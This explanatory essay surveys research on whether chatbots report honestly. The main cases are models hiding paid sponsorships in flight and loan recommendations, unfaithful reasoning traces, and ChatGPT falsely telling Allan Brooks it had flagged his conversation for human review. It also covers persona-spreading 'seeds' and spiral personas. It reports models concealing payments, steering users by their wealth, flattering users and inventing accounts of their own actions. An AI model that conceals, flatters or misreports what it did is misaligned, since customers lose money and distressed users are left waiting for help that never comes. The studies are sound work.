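A chatbot can also mislead someone by giving a true reason for its recommendation but leaving out the one that decided it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. Each model received hidden instructions to favour three named airlines that were sponsors. A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai.

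The model could recommend either of two flights. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. Both left New York on the same afternoon, and nearly every flight in the researchers' list made one stop. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsor's flight was more expensive but, on average, no better. Most models still recommended it often. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so 83% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus never did when it reasoned before answering.

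The models also read a description of the customer, who might be a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. On average they recommended the sponsor's flight to 64.1% of the well-off customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told *The Indian Express* that in one setting Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so for 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income users. The paper's appendix confirms the gap but gives 65% and 8% for that model, so the press figures are doubtful.

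Another part of the study concerned payday loans, short-term loans at very high interest. The user was in trouble, for instance a few hundred dollars short of the rent, and the model had hidden instructions to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Liu states that all but one model recommended the loans over 60% of the time. This matches the paper, though this part covered only ten of the 23 models. The exception was Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the loans 0% to 1% of the time.

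### How often the models disclosed the sponsorship

To measure disclosure, Wu and colleagues had the customer ask to book the cheaper airline by name. They counted how often the model brought up the sponsor's flight anyway, how often it described that flight as better, and how often it left out the price or the sponsorship. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies.

When models raised the sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They left out the price only 21% of the time, and the worst offenders were mostly older models. The ranges below cover richer and poorer customers, with and without reasoning where the researchers tested both:

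| Model | Described the sponsor's flight as better | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-4o | 33–47% | 29–56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Grok praised the sponsor's flight almost every time but disclosed the sponsorship more often than most models. Claude hardly ever praised the flight but almost never told the customer why it had come up. A rule against biased praise would therefore catch different models than a rule requiring disclosure.

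Wu and colleagues recorded whether a model favoured the sponsor's flight in its description, but not which reasons it gave. They detected no false statements about features such as cost, duration or stops, so any specific praise of those features was probably accurate. A chatbot can easily find accurate praise for a sponsor's flight. In their list of flights, Lufthansa lands in Mumbai at 14:30 and Singapore Airlines at 15:50, but Singapore Airlines leaves New York 45 minutes later. The chatbot can recommend Lufthansa "because it arrives 80 minutes earlier" if Lufthansa is the sponsor, or Singapore Airlines "because you'll have more time to get to the airport" if Singapore Airlines is. The customer can confirm either reason in the timetable without learning that an airline paid for the recommendation.

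The 65% figure depends on the judge. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with ten models whose weights are public and two from OpenAI. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ten models hid the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight, and the OpenAI models in 69%. Across all of the ten models' replies, including those that never mentioned the sponsor's flight, GPT-4o classified 33% as hiding a sponsorship, while a second judge, gpt-oss-120b, classified 5% that way. The paper reports no human labels for these replies to show which judge was more accurate.

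In their replication, they first made the mistake of letting the judge read the model's reasoning along with its reply to the customer, and they measured a concealment rate of 3%. The reasoning contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the hidden instructions, and the judge counted this as disclosure. When the judge saw only what the customer would see, the rate rose steeply. In those cases the reasoning trace mentioned the sponsorship but the answer did not, so a customer who read only the answer would not learn of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same kind of gap between traces and answers in other tests.

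Maier and colleagues also found payday lenders in all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 from the others. They searched the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies across the keyword tests and put the error rate below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if none were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

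Customers can reduce sponsored recommendations by changing how they word their request. When the request asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the ten models recommended the sponsor 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the rate to 2.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what to choose by. This works for two similar flights but is less helpful to someone who wants a good hotel and can't reduce "good" to a price.

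### What shoppers did

The earlier studies used simulated customers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each person chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

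| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

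The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people did. In the plain persuasion group, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted.

Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to argue for them added 34 points. A random draw had decided which books were sponsored, so the chatbot's promotion of a sponsored book over an unsponsored one was no evidence that the book was better. In his interview, Liu recommended clear labels for advertising, but in this experiment a label and a warning together lowered the rate by only 5.7 points. The standard errors allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly left most of the effect in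 place.

The shoppers don't seem to have ended up with books they disliked. When they were offered a dollar in exchange for their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. In a large catalogue, a random fifth of the books probably includes something for most tastes, and the chatbot could pick from that fifth to suit the reader. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. By contrast, a customer who buys a sponsored flight at twice the price loses several hundred dollars even if the flight is pleasant.

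People who notice advertising in a chatbot tend to resent it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of adverts inside chatbot answers, 22 participants said the adverts had lowered their trust. A company that wants to keep its users' trust therefore has a motive to make promotion hard to spot. However, Salvi's covert chatbot was less persuasive than the open one.

### Planting a hint

Wu and colleagues could tell when a reply left out the sponsorship because they had written it into the instructions. Researchers use the same idea to test whether a model's explanations are faithful in general. They add a detail that should not affect the answer to a question, see whether it does, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

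A common version uses multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question once without a hint. It then answers the same question with a hint added, such as "I think the answer is C, but I'd like to hear your view." If it chose something else the first time and C the second time, the hint probably caused the change. The faithfulness rate is

number of switches to the hinted answer where the explanation mentions relying on the hint ÷ number of switches to the hinted answer.

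Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. On 100 of them, it picks the hinted option even without the hint, so those questions can't be used to measure the hint's effect. On the other 900, adding the hint makes the model switch to the hinted option 300 times, and 60 of those 300 explanations acknowledge the hint. The faithfulness rate is 60/300, or 20%.

Models also change their answers at random when they answer a question twice, and an explanation shouldn't be marked as incomplete for omitting a hint that had no effect. Suppose that on another 60 of the 900 questions the model switched to an option that was neither its first answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so chance moved about 30 answers to each. About 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably also due to chance. Excluding them, the corrected rate is 60/270,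 or 22%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention the hints that sway their answers. In one version, a user suggested an answer. In another, the researchers reordered the options in the sample questions before the real one so that the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed these cues to wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers read mentioned the cue.

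In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test with models that write reasoning traces. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. When the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint they had used.

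Both of Chen's models date from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The rates also vary so much with the hint that no single figure describes a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because the model has to mention a bad hint to argue against it, but can follow a good one without mentioning it. The same review reports that reasoning models did substantially better than other models in one comparison, though that comparison used only hints in which the user suggested an answer.

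### Hotels in a random order

A 2026 study applied the same logic to a decision that people really do hand to chatbots. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose between five invented hotels and give a reason. The researchers randomised every detail of the hotels separately, including guest rating, price, number of reviews and position in the list. Over 3,024 choices per model, they could therefore measure how much each detail changed the chance of a recommendation:

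| Detail | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 points |
| High price | −30.0 points |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| Many reviews | +8.3 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points |
| Belongs to a chain | −1.8 points |

Being first in the list also helped modestly, on average about as much as cutting the price by $12 a night. For one model, the advantage was about ten times as large.

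Baig and colleagues compared these measured effects with the reasons the models had stated. The two orderings were broadly similar, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The stated reasons were therefore somewhat useful as a guide to what the models weighed overall. But the models acted on list position and the number of reviews without naming them, and they cited brand much more than its tiny influence justified. These patterns held whether the model wrote its reason before or after its choice.

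The earlier example was invented: a traveller accepted the Harbour for its short walk from the station, when the AI had recommended it only because it came first in a list. Baig's results suggest that something similar does happen, though list position is usually one influence among several. One recommendation wasn't enough to detect this, so she needed thousands of choices between hotels in random order.

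Researchers can also find unfaithful explanations without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a sensible argument each time, the arguments can't both be sound, and a bias towards "yes" may explain the answers better than either argument does. Models that write long reasoning traces did better on this test but weren't entirely faithful.

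### The dispute over reasoning traces

A low score on a planted-hint test doesn't prove that a model is being deceitful when it leaves out the hint. A hint can sway a model without anything in the model representing that influence, much as a shopper can prefer a product because it is at eye level and sincerely praise its flavour. Training mostly rewards good answers, and crediting sources doesn't improve a model's answers to exam questions. It looks worse when a model denies seeing a hint, but even that shows only that the model made a false statement, and doesn't establish why.

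The hints are also artificial, since few people add a wrong answer to the metadata of their question. A model might leave such a hint out of its explanation and still give a fair account of its reasons in ordinary use. Baig's study and the contradiction test partly answer this objection, because list order and reversed questions are both ordinary.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends traces on different grounds, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint names C, so the model examines C first, writes out four steps that support it and concludes that C is right. The trace omits why the model started with C, but if the four steps actually led it to the answer, the trace is incomplete rather than fabricated. The omission might not matter to someone studying how the model does algebra.

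Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the reader has to decide. For a customer, the omitted part may be the only part that matters. Even if a booking assistant accurately lists the steps it took to compare two flights, the customer would still want to know that one of the airlines had paid.

Other tests alter the trace itself. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had apparently not needed the written steps, which suggests they were post-hoc. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts that Lanham's team found faithfulness by this kind of measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. This would be awkward, since the most accurate models would give the least faithful explanations. But the team had tested only one family of models.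 The measure can also make a model look unfaithful just for being good at the task, because it will answer an easy question correctly with or without the steps.

Neither approach looks inside the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. The objection is fair, but in the planted-hint test, the inconsistency is enough to show that the explanation omits something that influenced the answer.

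The best defence of traces comes from hard tasks. A model can follow a simple hint such as "the answer is C" without mentioning it in the trace. In a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, the research organisation METR reported on hints that were too complicated to use without working them out in writing. The traces nearly always showed the model doing so. A reader can therefore learn a good deal from a trace when the task needs written steps, which is one reason to take a trace of a long calculation more seriously than a paragraph praising a hotel.

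Choosing between two flights takes hardly any written steps, so a preference for a sponsor can work like the simple hint. In Wu's study, reasoning lowered sponsored recommendations to poorer customers by 9.0 points on average and raised them for richer ones by 17.5, which suggests that the traces affected the recommendations. Maier and colleagues found the same sensitivity to customers' wealth when they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo exact figures. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% moved it by 7 points at most. "Because you can afford it" would have been a faithful reason, or at least part of one, in many of these cases, but a booking site is very unlikely to let its chatbot give it.

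### Justifications written after the choice

The defence of reasoning traces depends on the model writing the trace before the answer, so that the trace can help produce the answer. But in many recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, one algorithm picks the item and a separate language model then writes a sentence about why the user might like it. That sentence can't have caused the choice, and it can describe the cause accurately only if the language model has the relevant information and uses it.

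Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, call an explanation a "justification" when it is based on the recommended item rather than on how the system works. They distinguish two ways a justification can go wrong, one of which is factual error. In one of their invented examples, a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris". *Casino Royale* is not set in Paris, and the user may well spot the error.

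In their other example, the text recommends the same film because it is an action film about a spy, like the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films that the user enjoys. The description is true, but the system used collaborative filtering, which ignores what a film is about and recommends whatever was popular with people who liked the same things. A faithful explanation would be that other fans of those spy films liked this one too. Without it, the user has no reason to think that the recommendation came from other people's viewing records. Maes and colleagues point out that a company might prefer the unfaithful style because it makes the system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy.

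The difference can also matter to the user in small ways. If she hears that the system matched her taste for spy films, she may try to correct a bad recommendation by rating fewer of them, which could have little effect on a system that compares her with other viewers.

A language model's instructions can change the reason it gives for recommending an item while the item stays the same. In an experiment with instant coffee and hotels, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) had a model explain the same environmentally friendly item under four sets of instructions, for the same customer preferences. The experiment hid real brand names, prices and ratings from participants so that differences in their choices could be traced to the explanations. A shop could run the same comparison to find out which wording sells best, without changing how it picks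 products.

Making the language model more honest wouldn't help if a separate algorithm moves a sponsor's hotel to the top and gives the model only the hotel's name and description. The model would have no information about the sponsorship, so it could follow an instruction to be completely truthful, write only correct statements, and still leave out the payment. In Wu's study, by contrast, the model was instructed to favour a sponsor and could have disclosed that.

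## A chatbot's false account of its own workings: the Allan Brooks conversations

A language model can't disclose a payment it has no information about, but it can still answer questions about the system around it when it lacks the relevant information. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI, which runs it. ChatGPT replied that it was doing so, although it had no way to report anything.

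Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the conversations with Brooks's permission and analysed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The conversations, which run to over a million words, began with a question about pi and grew into a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT praised the theory, said that it had broken the encryption that protects payments, and urged Brooks to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, among others.

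Brooks had not finished high school and doubted much of this. The *New York Times* also examined the transcript and found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time (*Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, republished by the Indian outlet DT Next). Adler puts the episode at nearly a month. Brooks stopped believing on 24 May, after Google's chatbot Gemini put the chance that his discoveries were real at close to zero.

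### The report that ChatGPT could not make

Brooks then wrote that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately. When ChatGPT agreed, he asked whether it was telling the truth, and a few hours later he asked for the status of the report. Adler compared the replies with what ChatGPT can do:

| ChatGPT's claim | Adler's finding |
|---|---|
| It was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now" | False: ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review |
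| Brooks's language of distress "automatically triggers" a critical moderation flag | Unfounded: ChatGPT cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation |
| It had also triggered the flag "manually" | False: it has no such function |
| "Multiple critical flags" had gone in, and the conversation was "marked for human review" | Made up: ChatGPT can neither submit flags nor see them |

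OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT lacked these functions. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, writes that none of what ChatGPT told Brooks was true. That goes slightly too far. An automatic system may have flagged the conversation without ChatGPT having any information about the flag, in which case the second claim was true by luck.

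OpenAI does seem to have systems like the ones ChatGPT described, which made the story more plausible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint from another case, which alleges that an automated system flagged a user and deactivated his account in August 2025, and that an employee reviewed the case the next day and restored the account.

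Brooks also demanded proof. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a reply that named the departments handling his report, listed the harms under review and described what would happen next. The complaint presents this reply as the answer to his demand for proof, while Adler quotes some of the same words as the answer to the request for a status update. The reply is as detailed as an official case record, but it gives no case number or contact that Brooks could have used to confirm it. A later reply, quoted in Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), assured him that "someone real" was reviewing the conversation because "the system saw your suffering".

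Brooks could not confirm or refute any of this from inside the chat. His only option was to ask OpenAI, which he did. After some automated messages, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots' mistakes. An agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler found no sign in the first several emails that anyone with the power to change things had seen Brooks's reports.

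The false assurances therefore did not stop Brooks from looking for help elsewhere, but a less persistent person might have waited for a review that nobody had started. Adler describes another distressed user, who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

Even Adler became unsure, although he had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT didn't have this ability. He told Nolan that the replies were "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether the company had added it since he left. He resolved his doubt by writing to OpenAI. Brooks had also written to the company but didn't get an answer.

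### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that newer versions directed distressed users to professional help and encouraged breaks during long sessions. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, in February 2026.

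According to Milton, OpenAI says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. The figure is hard to assess because, according to a commentary from Georgetown Law, OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and it warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

These changes concern distress and flattery, not the chatbot's false report. To prevent such reports, Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its functions, regularly testing whether it describes them accurately, and making honesty about them one of the product's principles. An accurate list would also help users who are not in distress, such as someone who asks a chatbot to send a reminder when it cannot send one.

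Brooks's lawsuit is unresolved. A California court was considering whether to handle it together with other suits, according to an order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had not filed its defence when Milton wrote in March 2026.

### Asking the model whether it is telling the truth

Brooks asked ChatGPT whether each doubtful claim was true, which would have been a sensible response to a person. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a "role playing loop", and it answered that it was not and that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys". ChatGPT supplied both the assurance and the evidence for it, and both were false.

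When asked "is that true?", ChatGPT had no record of a report to consult. It produced its answer the same way it had produced the claim, by continuing the conversation with likely text. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed parts of the transcript for the *New York Times*, calls chatbots "improv machines" because they build on whatever the conversation already contains. Asking a person whether she filed a report may reveal something that her promise to file it did not, because she can remember whether she did.

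If ChatGPT would reply "yes, I have reported it" equally often whether or not it had, even fifty such replies are no evidence that it had. If each reply were instead 1.1 times as likely when ChatGPT had made the report, fifty independent replies would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 117, which is strong evidence. But the replies weren't independent, because ChatGPT's input for each one included its earlier reassurances. Opening a new chat might not have removed them, since a memory feature carried material from one conversation into the next.

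In an article for MIT Sloan, Dylan Walsh describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate the output of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by challenging it. The more they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. The article recommends checking the answers outside the chat.

Gemini did help Brooks, but only on the second attempt. According to Milton, Brooks had first described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini had replied that the theory would make him a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". When he asked again with neutral hypotheticals, Gemini dismissed the theory. The question had changed, but Gemini could not see ChatGPT's internal workings either time. The *New York Times* reporters also gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to continue, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

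ChatGPT's eventual confession deserves the same caution as its denials. It said that it had reinforced the story "because I saw logic, pattern, and structure", and that it was trained to help construct, not to deceive. Brooks could not check this explanation either. It fitted the conversation's new direction, as he was now angry and wanted an admission. ChatGPT also invented the report to OpenAI on the same day.

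The complaint nevertheless treats ChatGPT's list of the harms Brooks had suffered, such as skipped meals, as a sign that OpenAI knew about them. The list shows that the information was available to the model, but not that any employee had read it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Whether OpenAI's servers have flagged a conversation is a fact about something outside the model, so a model can report it correctly only if it is given the information, for instance through a tool that looks it up. A model might in principle do better at reporting how it reached an answer, because that is a fact about its own processing, but a well-known example from 2025 suggests that it can still get this wrong.

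Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. They described the work in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method called attribution graphs. The method works roughly like this:

1. A model processes text as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. The researchers train a second model to re-express them as "features", patterns that people can often label, such as "a number near 60" or "ends in 9".
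2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, then remove the weak ones. What remains is the attribution graph.
4. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

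When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The explanation is plausible, and anyone can check that the method gives 95, but Claude did not use that method. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, and separately learned to do arithmetic by whatever means produced right answers in training.

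Claude may have taken "how did you do that?" to mean "how does one do that?", as a pupil might. The attribution graph also depends on a second model that imitates the first imperfectly, the weakness that Afroogh and colleagues see in many post-hoc explanations. The fourth step is the main defence against that objection because it tests the graph on the original model. Planted-hint tests find omissions by comparing a model's answers, whereas attribution graphs can show what the model did instead.

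### Experiments on introspection

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether models can report on their own processing from the inside. They trained Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, to predict features of its own responses to prompts, such as the second character. They also trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on records of Llama's behaviour. If the records were all that mattered, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did, but Llama was right about 49% of the time and GPT-4o about 32%. Llama's advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, and it may have predicted its responses by partly producing them, without inspecting its own processing.

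For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a model. He added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

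A "yes" from this model is therefore good evidence that a trial contained an injection. A "no" is close to worthless as evidence, because if half of all trials contained an injection, it would lower the chance of one only from 50% to 44%.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason. It seems to have used something internal to decide whether the word was its own, and then produced a false explanation anyway. Lindsey warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion, and that injecting concepts puts models in a situation unlike any they meet in training or use.

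One objection to such experiments is that an injected concept may simply make a model more likely to write related words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses this by injecting a concept while the model processes the first part of a conversation and removing it before the question. The visible text is the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. Some internal traces of earlier processing must therefore remain available when a model explains itself, even without a written record. The paper does not claim that models have a dedicated capacity to monitor themselves.

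Building on Lindsey's definition, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The influence stays internal, which rules out a model that reads its own earlier text and infers that something was odd.
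- It arises from a representation of the state itself, and doesn't merely translate the state into words.

The schoolbook account of addition fails the first condition. These conditions don't apply to ChatGPT's claims about flags, because a flag isn't an internal state of the model. Even a model with perfect introspection would need OpenAI's records to report accurately on a flag.

### People who misreport their reasons

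People also give wrong accounts of why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a classic paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

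Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what would cause it. A shopper who says they chose a pair of stockings for its knit is giving a common reason for preferring stockings. Claude's account of addition looks similar because it describes how people commonly add. The hotel recommendations in Baig's experiment also look similar. Models favoured hotels near the top of a list, but their explanations did not include position as a reason.

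ChatGPT's error in the Brooks conversations was different from the shopper's. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the processes behind a judgement, which people often cannot observe, from facts such as what they were attending to or intended, which they usually know. The shopper may be wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings, but she knows that she chose one. ChatGPT, however, was wrong about whether it had done something at all. A customer service agent who gave Brooks the same replies would probably have been lying, and would have risked her job.

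People can also describe some of their thinking well, especially if they talk through a problem as they solve it, as the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980. The closest equivalent for a model is a reasoning trace written before the answer, but Brooks asked for explanations afterwards.

### Who can look inside

Tracing a model's processing requires access to its weights and the activity they produce. OpenAI has this access for ChatGPT and Anthropic has it for Claude, but users see only text. Companies keep the weights of their leading models private, partly because anyone who had them could run the model without paying.

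Outsiders can study models whose weights are public. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs of some small public models, but these graphs reveal little about why ChatGPT gave a particular reply.

The work also takes skill and time. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph could take hours even for a prompt of only tens of words. At that rate, tracing the whole of Brooks's conversation would be impractical.

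Simpler checks can use the text alone. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages, on more than 200 ChatGPT messages from one of Brooks's conversations. The classifiers marked 83% of the messages as over-validating him and 86% as showing unwavering agreement. These results were useful evidence of flattery, but they could not show whether a report existed.

OpenAI needed only its own records to check ChatGPT's claim. It could let users see whether a report about their own conversation exists, which would have allowed Brooks to check the claim himself. A company might reasonably refuse to reveal automatic flags, since people planning harm could use them to learn how to avoid detection, but this is no reason to withhold a receipt for a complaint that the user made himself.

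## Claims of symbiosis and alignment: the spiral personas of 2025

In 2025, many people had long conversations with chatbot characters that spoke of being united or aligned with their users. No record could show whether a chatbot is united or aligned with its user, whereas OpenAI's records could have shown whether ChatGPT had reported Allan Brooks's conversation.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) named these characters spiral personas, after a symbol that recurs in their writing. A persona is a character that a language model plays in conversation. It can have its own name and style, and users can move it to another chat by pasting in a description of it.

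### From awakenings to manifestos

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Many people blamed a late April update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, but Lopez thinks it came too late.

She describes a typical course of events, though the timing and order varied. In April, a user would report having "awakened" a chatbot. By May, the same user was posting on Reddit on the chatbot's behalf, usually with a long manifesto the chatbot had written about its own consciousness. Users called such a pair a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic.

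By June, some users and their AI personas were spreading "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chats. Others made "spores", collections of text from which a user could restore a particular character. They also founded Reddit forums, Discord groups and websites, and campaigned for AI rights. By July, some accounts were posting almost entirely AI-written text. Activity fell in August, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although OpenAI restored the model within days in response to user protests.

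Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them produced a character of this kind. Gizmodo, drawing on *Rolling Stone*, describes groups whose members kept seeing the same words from different companies' chatbots, including "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice".

### Symbiosis, union and "alignment"

Lopez writes that the relationship between user and AI is "analogous to symbiosis", and that it becomes parasitism when it harms the user. Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close association between species, including harmful ones, so the word doesn't imply that the user benefits. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a condensed version of Lopez's post, applies the analogy to cases where an AI expresses intentions that did not come from the user and the user's participation allows it to pursue them.

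In their writing, the characters present union as good. Lopez interprets the spiral as "a symbol of AI unity", self-awareness and growth. Users often received the title "Flamebearer", in which the flame stood for the chatbot's supposed self-awareness.

Some messages were entirely emoji and alchemical signs, and Lopez asked several language models to translate one. Gemini's version included the phrase "empathy and ideas are brought into union", and GPT-5's included "repair and unity". Kimi K2 interpreted the same message as notes about "keeping human imagination safe", so the models may have added some of the talk of union when translating. A commenter on the post described an episode that lasted from April to late June: "I felt like the AI was connected directly to my brain".

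There is less evidence about the characters' use of "alignment". Lopez sympathises with those that campaigned for AI rights, but complains that some had "co-opted the term 'alignment'" and tells them to "knock it off". She does not explain what they meant by it. If a character uses this technical term for a feeling of closeness, the user may think the character has passed some kind of test.

*Dialectic or Spiral?* (2025), which grew out of its author's own partnership with an AI, attributes the difference between symbiosis and parasitism to "human vigilance, not AI properties". This makes users responsible for noticing when a character is taking over their identity, although their judgement may be the first thing it affects. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Lopez's finding that most of the cases started with one model, which suggests that the AI's properties matter a great deal.

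### What public accounts can show

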